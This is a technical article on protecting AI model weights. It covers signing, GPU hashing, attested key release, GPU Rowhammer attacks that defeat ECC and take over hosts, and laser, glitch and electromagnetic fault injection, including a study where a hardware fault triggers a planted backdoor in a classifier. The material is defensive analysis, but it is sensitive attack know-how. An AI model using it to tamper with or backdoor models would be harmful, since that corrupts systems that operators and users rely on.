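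In May 2026, a package listing showed Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released the previous October, as the newest version and gave its development status as "Alpha". In June 2026, OpenSSF listed the model-signing project at its Sandbox stage, while Sigstore itself had already reached the Graduated stage. OWASP's development guidance still states that no standard exists for signing models, on a page recent enough to refer to OWASP's 2026 language-model list.

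### Hashing 100 gigabytes

Verification has to read every byte of the model. SHA-256 works through a file in blocks of 64 bytes and needs the result from one block before it can finish the next, so a single 100-gigabyte file takes about 1.6 billion steps in sequence. A CPU can hash several shards at once on different cores, but it can't split the hashing of a single file across them.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, say that hashing 100 gigabytes on a CPU can take several minutes. They also estimate that hashing 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each would take 50 to 100 hours, which works out at only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes. Either delay is tolerable on a server that loads one model and runs it for weeks. It is more of a problem for a service that starts extra servers whenever demand rises, or for a company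 that checks dozens of model variants a day.

Spoczynski and Melara of Intel propose moving the hashing to the GPU. The GPU splits the model into chunks and hashes many of them at once. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until only one value remains, which produces a structure called a Merkle tree. If one of 100,000 chunks changes, the GPU recomputes that chunk's hash and the roughly 17 hashes above it in the tree instead of hashing the entire model again. The final value differs from the ordinary SHA-256 hash of the file, so the publisher and the user have to agree on the chunk size and tree layout beforehand.

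The paper claims that this reduces verification of a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, and elsewhere it promises less than a millisecond per gigabyte. It has a heading for performance results but reports no measured times, so neither claim has experimental support. The first is at least plausible, because copying 100 gigabytes takes about three seconds at the 32 gigabytes per second that the paper gives for the connection between CPU and GPU. But copying at that rate takes 31 milliseconds per gigabyte before any hashing, so the faster figure could apply only to weights already in GPU memory.

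Hashing the weights on the GPU is meant to improve security as well as speed. If the CPU checks the file, an attacker could still change the weights on their way to the GPU, a weakness known as a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Hashing the copy in GPU memory would close the part of the gap that comes before loading. The plan also relies on attestation, a hardware-signed statement of what software or data a machine has loaded, to prove that the check took place.

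Spoczynski and Melara list attestation as a future feature. It depends on TDX Connect, an Intel technology that extends a protected virtual machine to include the GPU. Without attestation, a compromised host could skip the check and report success. Their sample code for loading a model also reads the file once to hash it and again to load it into CPU memory, so someone who swapped the file between the two reads would get past the check.

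### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved these exact files, but not that the files are safe. Help Net Security's *Why SBOMs, signing, and provenance still don't tell you if software is* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that ordinary software can be signed and still behave maliciously, and that an attacker can compromise a trusted supplier's update. Likewise, if someone poisoned a model before the developer signed it, the manifest will contain the correct hashes of the poisoned model.

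Someone who steals the publisher's private key can sign anything. An attacker inside the build system, the machines that prepare a model for release, doesn't need the key, because the publisher's normal process will sign whatever those machines produce. Fogel and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier can't detect either case.

This matters for their attack scenario, in which someone rewrites and re-signs the Qwen files through a hacked repository, a malicious download mirror or a compromised conversion service. The mirror's operator would have to sign with a different key, so users would catch the change only if they checked who signed the file as well as whether the signature was valid. A compromised official service might have access to the publisher's key, in which case the file would pass both checks.

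Converting a model by rounding its weights to a smaller format changes almost every byte, so the original signature no longer matches. Spoczynski and Melara note that each such step requires new hashes and a new signature. The user then has to trust whoever converted the model as well as the original developer. Signatures on old releases usually remain valid, so an attacker could substitute an earlier model with a known flaw unless the user also checks the version.

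Like any load-time check, a signature also misses later changes to the weights in memory, unless the operator repeats the check during serving.

### What confidential computing adds

Confidential computing runs software in a hardware-isolated environment that the machine's administrator can't inspect. It can make loading a model conditional on attestation. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes one such system, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), from the confidential computing company OPAQUE.

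Under WCM, the developer distributes the weights in encrypted form. When the customer's server starts the model-serving software, the software requests a single-use challenge value from a key broker. The CPU and, if the developer requires it, the GPU then produce signed evidence that ties the challenge to a measurement of the running software. The broker checks the signatures, the certificates and the freshness of the evidence. If everything meets the developer's conditions, the broker releases the decryption key in a form that only this software can open.

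A compromised host can skip an ordinary signature check, but a host that fails WCM's check never gets readable weights. WCM's main purpose is to keep the model confidential by stopping customers from copying it. It also helps protect integrity, mostly because the developer can require approved loading software, which can verify the weights' hashes where the administrator can't interfere.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on servers with AMD and Intel processors. Outsiders can't confirm this with the public test suite alone, because its 91 checks use synthetic evidence and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. Like signing, attestation depends on keeping a key secret. If an attacker has extracted the secret key from a chip, the broker can't distinguish forged evidence from real evidence. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing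 chips.

The decision to release the weights also comes before the first request, as OPAQUE's Imran Siddique writes in Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The developer can withdraw access later if the agreed conditions change, but the exchange described here measures the software at launch, so it would not detect a weight changing in GPU memory afterwards.

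It is less clear whether the hardware would detect this. Spoczynski and Melara say that Intel's TDX checks the integrity of a virtual machine's memory, but that memory is on the CPU side. They treat GPU memory encryption as a feature of future hardware. Neither their paper nor the account of WCM describes a current GPU that authenticates each value it reads back from its own memory, so operators shouldn't assume that a GPU does this just because its maker supports confidential computing.

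Encrypting the memory wouldn't be enough. With a common method that encrypts 16 bytes at a time, one flipped bit in the encrypted data scrambles the whole block when the chip decrypts it. That would ruin eight 16-bit weights instead of one, and without a separate integrity check the GPU would keep using them. Blocking unauthorised writes wouldn't be enough either, because Rowhammer doesn't need write access to the victim's memory.

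## Rowhammer attacks on memory that holds model weights

Rowhammer gets past access controls by exploiting the electrical behaviour of the memory chip. In July 2025, researchers reported eight flipped bits on one NVIDIA card. By August 2026, they could take over a computer whose GPU had error correction switched on. The later attacks are much more dangerous for model weights, mainly because they give the attacker ordinary write access to memory instead of a few bit flips in places the attacker did not choose.

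### Why reading one row disturbs another

DRAM stores bits as charges in cells, which are arranged in rows, with thousands of rows in each bank. To read any data, the chip must open a whole row and copy it into a buffer that all the rows in the bank share. Each opening, called an activation, makes a little charge leak from cells in neighbouring rows. One activation is harmless, but thousands in quick succession can drain a weak cell enough that the chip misreads its bit.

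Refreshing a row limits the damage by reading its contents and writing them back at full strength, which undoes any partial leakage. In GDDR6, the memory on the cards that researchers have attacked, every row is refreshed at least once every 32 milliseconds. But if a cell has already flipped, the refresh writes back the wrong value, and the error stays until something overwrites it.

An attacker has 32 milliseconds to make enough activations to flip a bit. *GPUThor*, a University of Toronto paper, tested four NVIDIA cards and found that the most easily disturbed cells flipped after 12,300 to 15,800 activations. Its attack reaches up to 110,000 in 32 milliseconds, 6.6 times as many as GPUHammer, the first attack on this kind of memory. GPUHammer must have managed about 17,000, barely enough to flip the weakest cells, which probably explains why it found so few flips.

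Whether a weak cell flips also depends on the values stored in it and in neighboring cells, and each cell usually flips in only one direction. The most damaging flip in a 16-bit weight is nearly always from 0 to 1, so an attacker usually cannot cause it with a cell that only flips from 1 to 0.

Memory makers have added a defence called Target Row Refresh (TRR). The chip samples row activations, identifies rows that open unusually often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. But it can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers also open many decoy rows to keep it from tracking the ones they are hammering.

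Activations of decoys don't disturb the victim. The first four GPU attacks spread their activations roughly evenly over decoys and real targets. GPUThor concentrates them on the real targets and still evades TRR. Researchers had already done this on CPUs with the Blacksmith attack, which produced up to 550,000 bit flips per gigabyte in DDR4 memory.

### How error correction can make an error worse

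Workstation GPUs can also protect their memory with error-correcting code (ECC). The usual code, SECDED (single error correction, double error detection), corrects one wrong bit in a block and detects two.

A toy version with eight bits is enough to show the principle. Number the first seven bits from 1 to 7. Three of them are check bits, which the hardware sets so that the positions of all the 1s cancel out:

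$$s = \bigoplus_{i\,:\,b_i = 1} i = 0.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for XOR, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The eighth bit makes the total number of 1s even. If bit 5 flips, $s$ changes from 0 to 5, the position of the error, and the number of 1s becomes odd.

| Bits that flip | New value of $s$ | Number of 1s | What the hardware does | Wrong bits afterwards |
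|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Odd | Flips bit 5 back | None |
| 3 and 5 | 6 | Even | Reports an uncorrectable error | Two |
| 3, 5 and 7 | 1 | Odd | Flips bit 1 | Four |

The hardware cannot distinguish the three flips in the last row from a single flip in bit 1. It therefore flips bit 1, which adds a fourth error, and counts the event as a successful correction. This miscorrection is a form of silent data corruption because nothing reports that the data is wrong.

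NVIDIA doesn't publish its error-correcting code. The Toronto researchers inferred from errors they provoked on an RTX A6000 that one byte of check bits protects each 16 bytes of data, which can hold eight 16-bit weights. A silent error would then usually need three bit flips among those eight weights.

That layout can't be quite right, though, if the code detects every double flip. The 128 data bits and 8 check bits make 136 bits. Each single flip must have its own error pattern, and so must each of the 135 double flips that include a given bit. That makes 271 different patterns, but eight check bits can express only 255 besides the pattern for "no error". Either the check bytes of neighbouring blocks work together in some way, or a few double flips escape detection.

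An uncorrectable error is hard to miss on these workstation cards, because the driver stops every program on the GPU and the card needs a reset before anyone can use it again. The reset also replaces the affected row with a spare.

### GPUHammer and the price of switching ECC on

Lin and colleagues ran GPUHammer on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6. ECC would have corrected the isolated bit flips they obtained if it had been on. According to The Hacker News (2025), NVIDIA responded by urging customers to enable ECC, while noting that the risk varies with the memory device, platform and settings. AMD responded similarly in its bulletin on the attack, noting that its own GDDR6 cards support ECC.

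Error-correcting code (ECC) protection slows machine-learning inference on the A6000 by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of the memory. On a 48-gigabyte card that is 3 gigabytes, or room for 1.5 billion weights at two bytes each. An operator who rents out GPUs by the hour, or who is struggling to fit a model onto one card, therefore has a reason to leave ECC off.

GPUHammer also looked weaker than it was because of the card used to test it. The Toronto researchers later ran the same technique on four banks of an RTX A5000 and got 658 bit flips. The A4000, A4500 and A6000 gave between 19 and 23.

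### From one flipped bit to control of the machine

Three more attacks, GeForge, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer, followed in 2026. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* describes the research teams as working independently. GeForge and GPUBreach produced hardly more bit flips than GPUHammer, while GDDRHammer produced many more. All three attacked a new target, the GPU's page tables.

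A page table translates the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory, and so determines which memory the program can reach. Flipping one bit in an entry makes that entry refer to a different location. If the attacker can arrange for that location to hold another page table, they can edit the second table to give themselves access to all of the GPU's memory. They can then reach the host computer's memory and take over the whole machine.

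| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000, ECC off | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Ruined an image classifier |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Took control of the host with its IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Took control of the host with its IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Took control of the host with its IOMMU off |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Took control of the host, later also with ECC on |

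The IOMMU (input–output memory management unit) is hardware that restricts which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* (2026), GPUBreach bypassed it using a flaw in NVIDIA's driver, which the researchers confirmed on other NVIDIA GPUs and driver versions. They reported their findings to NVIDIA, Google, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft in November 2025, and Google paid them a bounty.

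The flip counts come from the comparison in *GPUThor*, which lists 94.8 flips per bank for GDDRHammer. TechRadar gives 129, but for a card it calls the RTX 6000, so the two figures may be for different hardware. Both are many times GPUHammer's two flips per bank.

Control of the page tables matters far more for model weights than the number of bit flips. A GPUHammer attacker depends on a weak memory cell that happens to store part of an important weight and flips in the right direction. An attacker who controls the page tables can set any or all of the weights to exact values. They could copy in a full set of weights that they had privately retrained to include a backdoor, and the result would not look like a hardware fault. The same access lets them read the weights, so confidentiality is lost along with integrity.

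An attacker who controls the host could also replace the model file, so that the change survives a restart, and tamper with the software that checks the weights or with the reference values it uses. A check that runs on the same machine would then offer very little protection. These consequences follow from the access that the researchers demonstrated, but the researchers did not use that access to poison a model.

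### Why more flips defeat ECC

In the spring of 2026, ECC still seemed to be a sufficient defense. *GPUThor* states that ECC mitigated all the earlier GPU attacks, and basic probability theory makes that easy to believe. Sims, however, wrote in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that ECC could only slow GDDRHammer down.

Suppose $N$ flips fall at random among $B$ blocks, where each block has its own error correction. The expected numbers of blocks with two and three flips are then roughly

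$$E_2 \approx \frac{N^2}{2B}, \qquad E_3 \approx \frac{N^3}{6B^2}.$$

One gigabyte contains about 67 million 16-byte blocks. At GDDRHammer's rate of 758 flips per gigabyte, the first formula gives one double flip in roughly 230 gigabytes, and the card has only 48. GPUThor produces about 150 times as many flips on the same model of card. Because the number of double flips grows with the square of the number of flips, double flips become about 23,000 times as common.

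The Toronto researchers measured this with ECC off. They attacked four banks on each of four cards, for 24 hours per bank.

| Card | Flips in four banks | Flips per gigabyte | Double flips found in 16-byte blocks | Double flips expected from random placement | Triple flips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
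| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 | 266 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 | 49 | 0 |

The simple formula comes surprisingly close to the observed counts. The flips cluster slightly, but GPUThor causes so many that some land in the same block by chance, so there is no need to assume it has a special way of hitting the same block twice. For triple flips on the A5000, the formula gives 0.5 and the researchers found two, but the difference means little with such small numbers.

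With ECC off, the higher flip rate also makes a takeover much faster. The researchers needed 21.9 hours to gain control of the machine with the A6000 using GPUHammer's technique, most of it spent looking for a usable weak cell, and 1.1 minutes using GPUThor.

### What the researchers showed with ECC on

The researchers could test ECC only on the A6000 in their own laboratory, because the cloud provider from which they rented the A4000, A4500 and A5000 gave them no way to enable it. In a campaign on four banks of the A6000, they recorded 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent miscorrection.

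Many press reports wrongly say that the errors in the table above occurred with ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports 387 double-bit errors and two triple-bit errors with ECC on, and TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* and CyberInsider make the same mistake. These numbers are the totals of the table's two columns, and they count flips that ECC would have had to handle if it had been on. The Next Web also reports that the attack gives full control on all four cards with ECC enabled, but the researchers showed this only on the A6000.

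With ECC on, the most reliable effect is a crash. The researchers caused about one uncorrectable error per hour, although press accounts say one every two hours. Using a node reset time of 0.3 hours from an earlier study of cloud machines, they calculate that an attacker could keep a server down for about five and a half hours a day. They extrapolate that the A5000 would have an error every 20 minutes. The A6000 also ran out of spare rows in one bank within 18 hours and flagged itself as eligible for replacement.

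Crashes reduce availability, but they don't leave a model running on wrong weights. The takeover is more worrying and depends on two weaknesses in how the GPU handles errors.

The first weakness is that the GPU lets running programs continue for up to 10 milliseconds after it detects an uncorrectable error, and they can use the corrupted data during that time. The hardware also tries and fails to repair the error, which leaves about five wrong bits on average instead of two. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 were in positions useful for attacking a page table. Ten milliseconds was long enough to gain control of the host, but only with the IOMMU off.

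The second weakness is miscorrection. As with the three flips in the toy code, the GPU counted the one silent error on the A6000 as corrected, changed a fourth bit and kept running. Because the GPU did not crash, the researchers did not have to rush to complete the attack, and they gained control of the host even with the IOMMU on.

The only evidence against ECC and the IOMMU together is one triple flip on one card. It proves that the combination can fail, but gives little indication of how often an attacker would succeed on another A6000, let alone on a different model of card. The preparation took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes. The researchers had the card to themselves, so they demonstrated an ordinary user becoming administrator of a machine, but not one cloud customer attacking another with ECC on.

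The difference between detected and silent errors matters even more for weights. If an attacker uses a detected error to rewrite weights in GPU memory, the driver stops the model within 10 milliseconds and the operator has to reload it from the file, which removes the change. To poison the model for longer, the attacker needs a silent error or has to take over the host within those few milliseconds. Flipping weights directly would be harder still, because the triple flip would have to fall inside an important block of the model. With ECC on, *GPUThor* reports crashes and takeovers but no experiment on a model's weights.

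### Which GPUs are exposed, and to whom

To carry out a Rowhammer attack on a GPU, an attacker has to run their own program on it. Someone who only sends prompts to a hosted chatbot has no practical way to do this, because the provider's software controls how the GPU reads its memory. The attacker could be another customer on a shared card, or an employee with an ordinary account on a shared workstation. The Next Web adds that a card with a single user is also exposed if it runs untrusted code, such as a downloaded package or an AI agent's own programs. The Next Web also lists downloaded models, but these are a risk only if they come with code, which a Safetensors file does not contain.

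The attack also requires a vulnerable card. GPUThor caused no flips on the other rented GPU models, which included the A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090 and A30. These cards use GDDR6, the related GDDR6X or HBM2, a type of stacked memory common in servers. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA also reports no flips on GDDR6X or the newer HBM2e.

The A10 showed no flips, although it has the same processor design as the A6000 and also uses GDDR6. An operator therefore can't use processor design and memory type alone to tell whether a card is vulnerable. The researchers suggest that the cards' memory may implement TRR differently. They tested one gigabyte of memory on each card with an attack developed on other cards, so the A10 and the other cards that showed no flips may still be vulnerable.

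The evidence that GDDR7 resists Rowhammer is weaker than the press coverage implies. The Next Web says the researchers found no bit flips on GDDR7, but their paper's list of cards includes no GDDR7 model. The RTX 5090, which uses GDDR7, showed no flips in 2025, according to Wccftech's *Research Reveals GPUHammer’s Capability To Destroy AI Model Accuracy*. However, that test used the much weaker GPUHammer technique.

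Nobody has reported a bit flip on the A100, a server GPU that many companies have used to train large models. It showed none in the 2025 tests, and neither did the A30, a related card with HBM2, when researchers attacked it with GPUThor. The Next Web cites a report that a takeover could still work on the A100, but the GPUThor researchers didn't test one. They argue that its ECC is no stronger than the A6000's, so a triple flip could get past it in the same way. That is a reasonable inference about what triple flips would do, but no evidence yet shows that an attacker can cause them on an A100. The A100 can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, which makes it harder to crash other customers' work.

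A cloud customer who rents an older workstation card with ECC off has more reason to worry. *GPUBreach* notes that users who have a card to themselves, or who don't run machine learning, may also leave ECC off to avoid the overhead. *GPUBreach* does not consider NVIDIA's features for dividing one GPU among several customers, because they are mainly found on server cards with HBM, where nobody had demonstrated a Rowhammer attack.

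Sims notes that nobody has reported Rowhammer in use outside research. This is mildly reassuring, though an operator who saw a model fail after a single bit flip, or saw a GPU reset, would probably blame faulty hardware. Easier methods are also a good reason for the lack of cases, since an attacker who can steal an administrator's password or replace a model file doesn't need to spend four days looking for weak memory cells.

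These attacks may soon take less effort. The code for GPUBreach is already public, and the GPUThor team plans to release its own on 15 November 2026, the opening day of the conference where it will present the paper. Until then, anyone who wants to repeat the GPUThor attack has to rebuild it from the paper.

### What NVIDIA and the researchers recommend

The researchers reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026 and agreed to keep it secret until 25 August. NVIDIA published its security notice a few days before that date. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for scientists, summarised the notice for the people who run its machines. NVIDIA still recommends enabling ECC, but it now also advises operators to enable the IOMMU and check that it works, to use data-centre GPUs where they need higher assurance, to monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, and to review how they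 share GPUs between users. OSG adds that a driver update can't fully fix the problem.

The IOMMU is of limited help for model weights because it protects the host's memory from the GPU, and the weights in use are in the GPU's own memory. An attacker who has corrupted the GPU's page tables can still reach them with the IOMMU on. It is worth turning on anyway, because it makes it harder for the attacker to go on to reach the model file and the checking software.

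Keeping untrusted users off the GPU protects the weights more directly. According to The Next Web, the researchers advise against sharing a physical GPU between customers who don't trust each other. Following this advice requires more GPUs, which is presumably why not all cloud providers do it.

Monitoring should work fairly well against the attacks that researchers have demonstrated. Double flips are rare compared with single ones, so an attacker trying to cause a double or triple flip will usually cause many corrected errors first. The researchers recommend watching for a sudden rise in corrected errors, but they also found that the counter for these errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then almost stops. An administrator who looks only at the daily total could therefore underestimate a large attack. The record of replaced rows doesn't reveal silent errors, because only uncorrectable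 errors trigger a replacement.

A more complete solution needs different memory hardware. One option is memory with a stronger error-correcting code, such as Chipkill, which can correct several wrong bits from the same chip and is already used in some servers. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, a paper from NVIDIA's research division, used neutron beams to cause errors in GPU memory and proposed codes that reduce the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude compared with SECDED. But those codes rely on the way particle strikes damage neighbouring bits, and Rowhammer flips look much more randomly scattered, so the improvement might not carry over.

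Newer memory types such as HBM3 and GDDR7 also have error correction inside the memory chip. This should reduce the number of errors that reach the GPU, but the Toronto researchers don't expect it to stop multiple bit flips. Other researchers have bypassed similar protection in DDR5 memory for CPUs.

The other option is to prevent the flips. Refresh Management gives the memory extra time to refresh threatened rows when a bank is unusually busy. Per-Row Activation Counting keeps a count for every row, so decoy rows can't stop the hammered rows from being tracked. The researchers think Refresh Management may be part of the reason they found no flips on GDDR6X. Neither defence can be added to existing cards whose memory lacks it, so the operators of those cards have to rely on ECC, isolation and their own checks of the weights.

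## Voltage, clock and laser faults, and hardware that fails by accident

A Rowhammer attacker only has to run a program on the right machine. Someone with physical access to the device, or whose circuit shares its power supply, can also make it miscalculate without changing any stored weights. Ageing or badly made chips produce similar errors without an attacker.

### Glitches, pulses and laser light

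A clock signal divides a digital chip's work into steps. Between two ticks, signals travel through the logic, and at the next tick small storage circuits called latches capture whatever has arrived. The captured value is reliable only if

$$t_{\text{logic}}(V) + t_{\text{setup}} \le T.$$

Here $t_{\text{logic}}$ is the signals' travel time at supply voltage $V$, $t_{\text{setup}}$ is the short time a value must hold steady before the tick, and $T$ is the time between ticks. A voltage glitch briefly lowers $V$, which slows the signals. A clock glitch adds an early tick, which shortens $T$. Either glitch can make a latch capture an old or half-finished value.

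Both kinds of glitch use cheap equipment but disturb the whole chip. According to *SNIFF* (2020), attackers therefore normally use them to disrupt the order of instructions rather than to change particular data. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) adds that clock glitches have more predictable effects but are harder to deploy, because the attacker has to reach the clock wiring.

An electromagnetic pulse is more local than a voltage or clock glitch. A burst of current through a small coil creates a changing magnetic field, which induces a voltage of $-d\Phi/dt$ in a loop of the chip's wiring, where $\Phi$ is the magnetic flux through the loop (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, *The Weight of a Bit*, 2026). The pulse passes through the chip's package, so the attacker doesn't have to open it. A laser can hit single bits, but only on exposed silicon.

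| Method | What it usually corrupts | Precision | How long the error lasts | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitch | Instructions, intermediate results, data in transit | Low, but the timing can be exact | Usually one operation | The power supply, or a circuit that shares it |
| Clock glitch | Instructions, intermediate results | Low, with more predictable effects | Usually one operation | The clock wiring |
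| Electromagnetic pulse | Memory, instructions, intermediate results | A region of the chip | One operation, or until a reload | A coil close to the chip |
| Laser | Stored bits, bits during a read, instructions | One or two bits | One read, in the flash memory of a running chip | Bare silicon and laboratory equipment |

### Five chosen bits in a microcontroller

In *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023) attacked an ARM Cortex-M3, a small single-chip computer used in many household and industrial devices. The chip ran a network with 620 eight-bit parameters that read handwritten digits with 92% accuracy. The weights were stored in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power.

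The researchers milled away the chip's package and fired the laser as the processor read a weight. The light creates an extra current in the memory cell, so the chip reads a 0 as a 1. The laser can't cause the opposite error. In a positive INT8 weight, a false 1 in the top bit subtracts 128. A negative weight already has a 1 there, so it stays the same.

The researchers used a simulation to find the most damaging bits, then fired the laser only when the processor read the weights containing them. Five wrong bits out of 4,960 cut accuracy to 39%, and ten cut it to 25%. Further faults did no more harm. In an earlier test, the researchers fired at every weight as the processor read it. At the most damaging laser position, 25 wrong bits lowered accuracy by 65.5 percentage points, about as much as the ten chosen bits did.

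The stored weights stayed correct, so the laser had to fire again for every image. A checksum calculated while the laser was off would have matched. Researchers have also permanently set flash bits by aiming a laser at an unpowered microcontroller. The next checksum would catch that change.

Faults can also make a processor skip instructions. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, describe earlier work on softmax, the final step that turns a network's scores into probabilities. A clock glitch ended the softmax loop after the first class and left the values for all other classes at zero, so the network put every input in the first class.

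### A fault as the trigger

Hommes and colleagues used electromagnetic pulses and voltage glitches to change a single byte of the input or an intermediate result on an ARM Cortex-M4. An ordinary image classifier kept its normal accuracy despite these faults. The researchers had also prepared models with a backdoor triggered by the faulty byte, and these models put the image in the researchers' chosen class whenever the fault succeeded.

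The faults themselves were less reliable. Electromagnetic pulses produced the right byte in 5.8% to 34.3% of attempts, depending on the model and the operation, and voltage glitches did so in 32.2% to 100%. An attacker can keep trying, though. In one series of pulses, the first success came after a median of six attempts.

This kind of trigger is hard to find because it never appears in the input. When Hommes and colleagues put the trigger in one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image (a small colour photograph), three of four backdoor detectors found it. When they moved it to the output of the network's second convolutional layer, none of the four found it. A signature check might catch the prepared model, but it would not catch the fault.

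These success rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve. Both Dumont's and Hommes's teams had the target chip send a signal to help time the fault, whereas a real attacker would have to work out the timing, for instance from the chip's power consumption. *BarkBeetle* (2025), which used voltage glitches to steal a decision tree (a simpler kind of model), switched off the chip's built-in glitch detection.

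### One pulse, wrong answers until the next reload

Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, found that a single electromagnetic pulse can also do lasting damage. The stick is a USB accelerator that runs image classifiers. They fired one pulse at a sensitive spot, either one second after classification began or one second before, when the model was loaded but the stick was idle. They did this 256 times for each combination of model and timing.

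| Model | Pulse | Accuracy collapsed until reload | Smaller change in accuracy | Stick failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | During classification | 24% | 0.4% | 19% |
| ResNet-18 | Before | 18% | 0% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | During classification | 31% | 3% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | Before | 27% | 0% | 20% |
| VGG-11 | During classification | 19% | 16% | 40% |
| VGG-11 | Before | 29% | 23% | 12% |

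When the model collapsed, its accuracy fell from over 70% to under 5%, but the stick kept returning answers without an error message. Reloading the model restored its accuracy every time. The pulses fired at the idle stick show that a model can pass its load-time check and then become useless before it classifies its first image.

A run-time checksum of the weights might miss this too. The researchers couldn't tell whether the pulse had damaged the weights, the compiled instructions or settings such as scale factors, and the software offers no way to read the weights back. They suggest periodically classifying a few reference images with known answers and reloading the model if an answer changes.

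The percentages apply to one sensitive spot on one stick. When Kučerák and colleagues fired at 2,750 random positions while the stick was idle, only three pulses caused a clear collapse. An attacker with a second stick could look for a sensitive spot in advance, but it might not work on the target.

### A neighbour on the same power supply

Some voltage attacks don't require touching the device. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the user can configure after manufacture. If a cloud provider puts several customers' circuits on one FPGA, the circuits usually share its power network.

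*DeepStrike* (2021) describes a malicious circuit that draws so much power within a few clock cycles that the voltage also drops for the neighbouring customer. Signals in the neighbour's neural network then arrive late, and the chip calculates or loads wrong values. Cloud providers commonly ban the best-known power-wasting circuits, but the one in *DeepStrike* passes the automatic design check. *Deep-Dup* (2020) uses the same voltage drop to corrupt weights on their way to the accelerator, so the accelerator can receive wrong weights even when the copy in memory is correct.

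According to *FLARE* (2025), earlier attacks had to keep wasting power while the victim's circuit ran, which made them easier to catch by monitoring voltage. *FLARE* instead disturbs the chip while a customer's circuit is loading, which sends that circuit to another customer's part of the chip. The paper demonstrates this with harmless circuits, not a neural network. *Hacking the Fabric* (2024) also targets the loading stage, where a fault can leave a lasting error in the circuit. A damaged multiplier would give wrong products even if the model's weights were correct.

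### Why a checksum misses a wrong calculation

Each neuron computes a sum such as

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n.$$

If a glitch corrupts the product $w_3x_3$, $y$ is wrong even though every weight is correct. A checksum covers only the weights, so it still matches no matter how often the operator recalculates it.

The system has to test the calculation to catch the error. Hommes and colleagues added such a test to the routine that copies input data. Their version reads each byte twice, adding and then subtracting a different random number each time, and compares the results. It also checks the byte again after writing it. Out of 500 pulses, 21.4% set off the alarm and none produced an undetected fault. Two faults that caused the same wrong value in both reads could still get through, and protecting every multiplication in a large network this way would take far more computation.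 A test that takes less computation checks that the outputs of softmax add up to one, but it covers only that final step.

### What operators have measured

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* traces silent errors to faults in parts of the chip's logic that lack error protection. ECC doesn't help if the arithmetic unit produces the wrong number, because the memory stores that number correctly.

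The best-known counts of silent data corruption come from training runs. In 2024, Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 to it, and in 2023 Google estimated one such event every week or two for Gemini. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) and *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* still rely on these reports. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on data storage, gives the total number of unexpected interruptions in Meta's 54-day period as 419.

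Six cases in 54 days on Meta's 16,384 GPUs is about one per 400 GPU-years. At that rate, a company with eight GPUs would wait about 50 years for its first. This estimate is too reassuring because Meta could count only the errors its engineers noticed and traced. Engineers watch a model's error rate throughout training, so a sudden jump can reveal a fault. Once the model is serving users, the operator can't see such a jump without continuing to test it.

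The errors are also spread unevenly across machines, which the average does not show. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* says about one in 1,000 machines in Meta's fleet is affected. It also cites a 2007 study at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, which found 500 errors on 100 of the laboratory's 3,000 machines. At Meta's rate, an operator with 5,000 similar machines should expect about five bad ones, and each may give wrong answers repeatedly. Testing new hardware is of limited help, because heavy training can bring out defects that *LLM-PRISM* says would probably pass the factory's stress tests.

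Accidents also damage stored files. In a 41-month study of 1.53 million disk drives, published in 2008, checksums exposed over 400,000 corrupted blocks, including about 30,000 that the disk controllers had missed. A checksum on a model file protects well against this kind of accident.

### Random faults and chosen ones

A single flipped bit can change a weight from 0.05 to 3,277, and nobody can tell from the new value whether a laser, a cosmic ray or a worn-out memory cell flipped it. Attacks can be distinguished from accidents only by looking at many flips, because an attacker picks the bits that do the most damage, while accidental flips happen wherever the hardware is weak, regardless of what the bits mean to the model.

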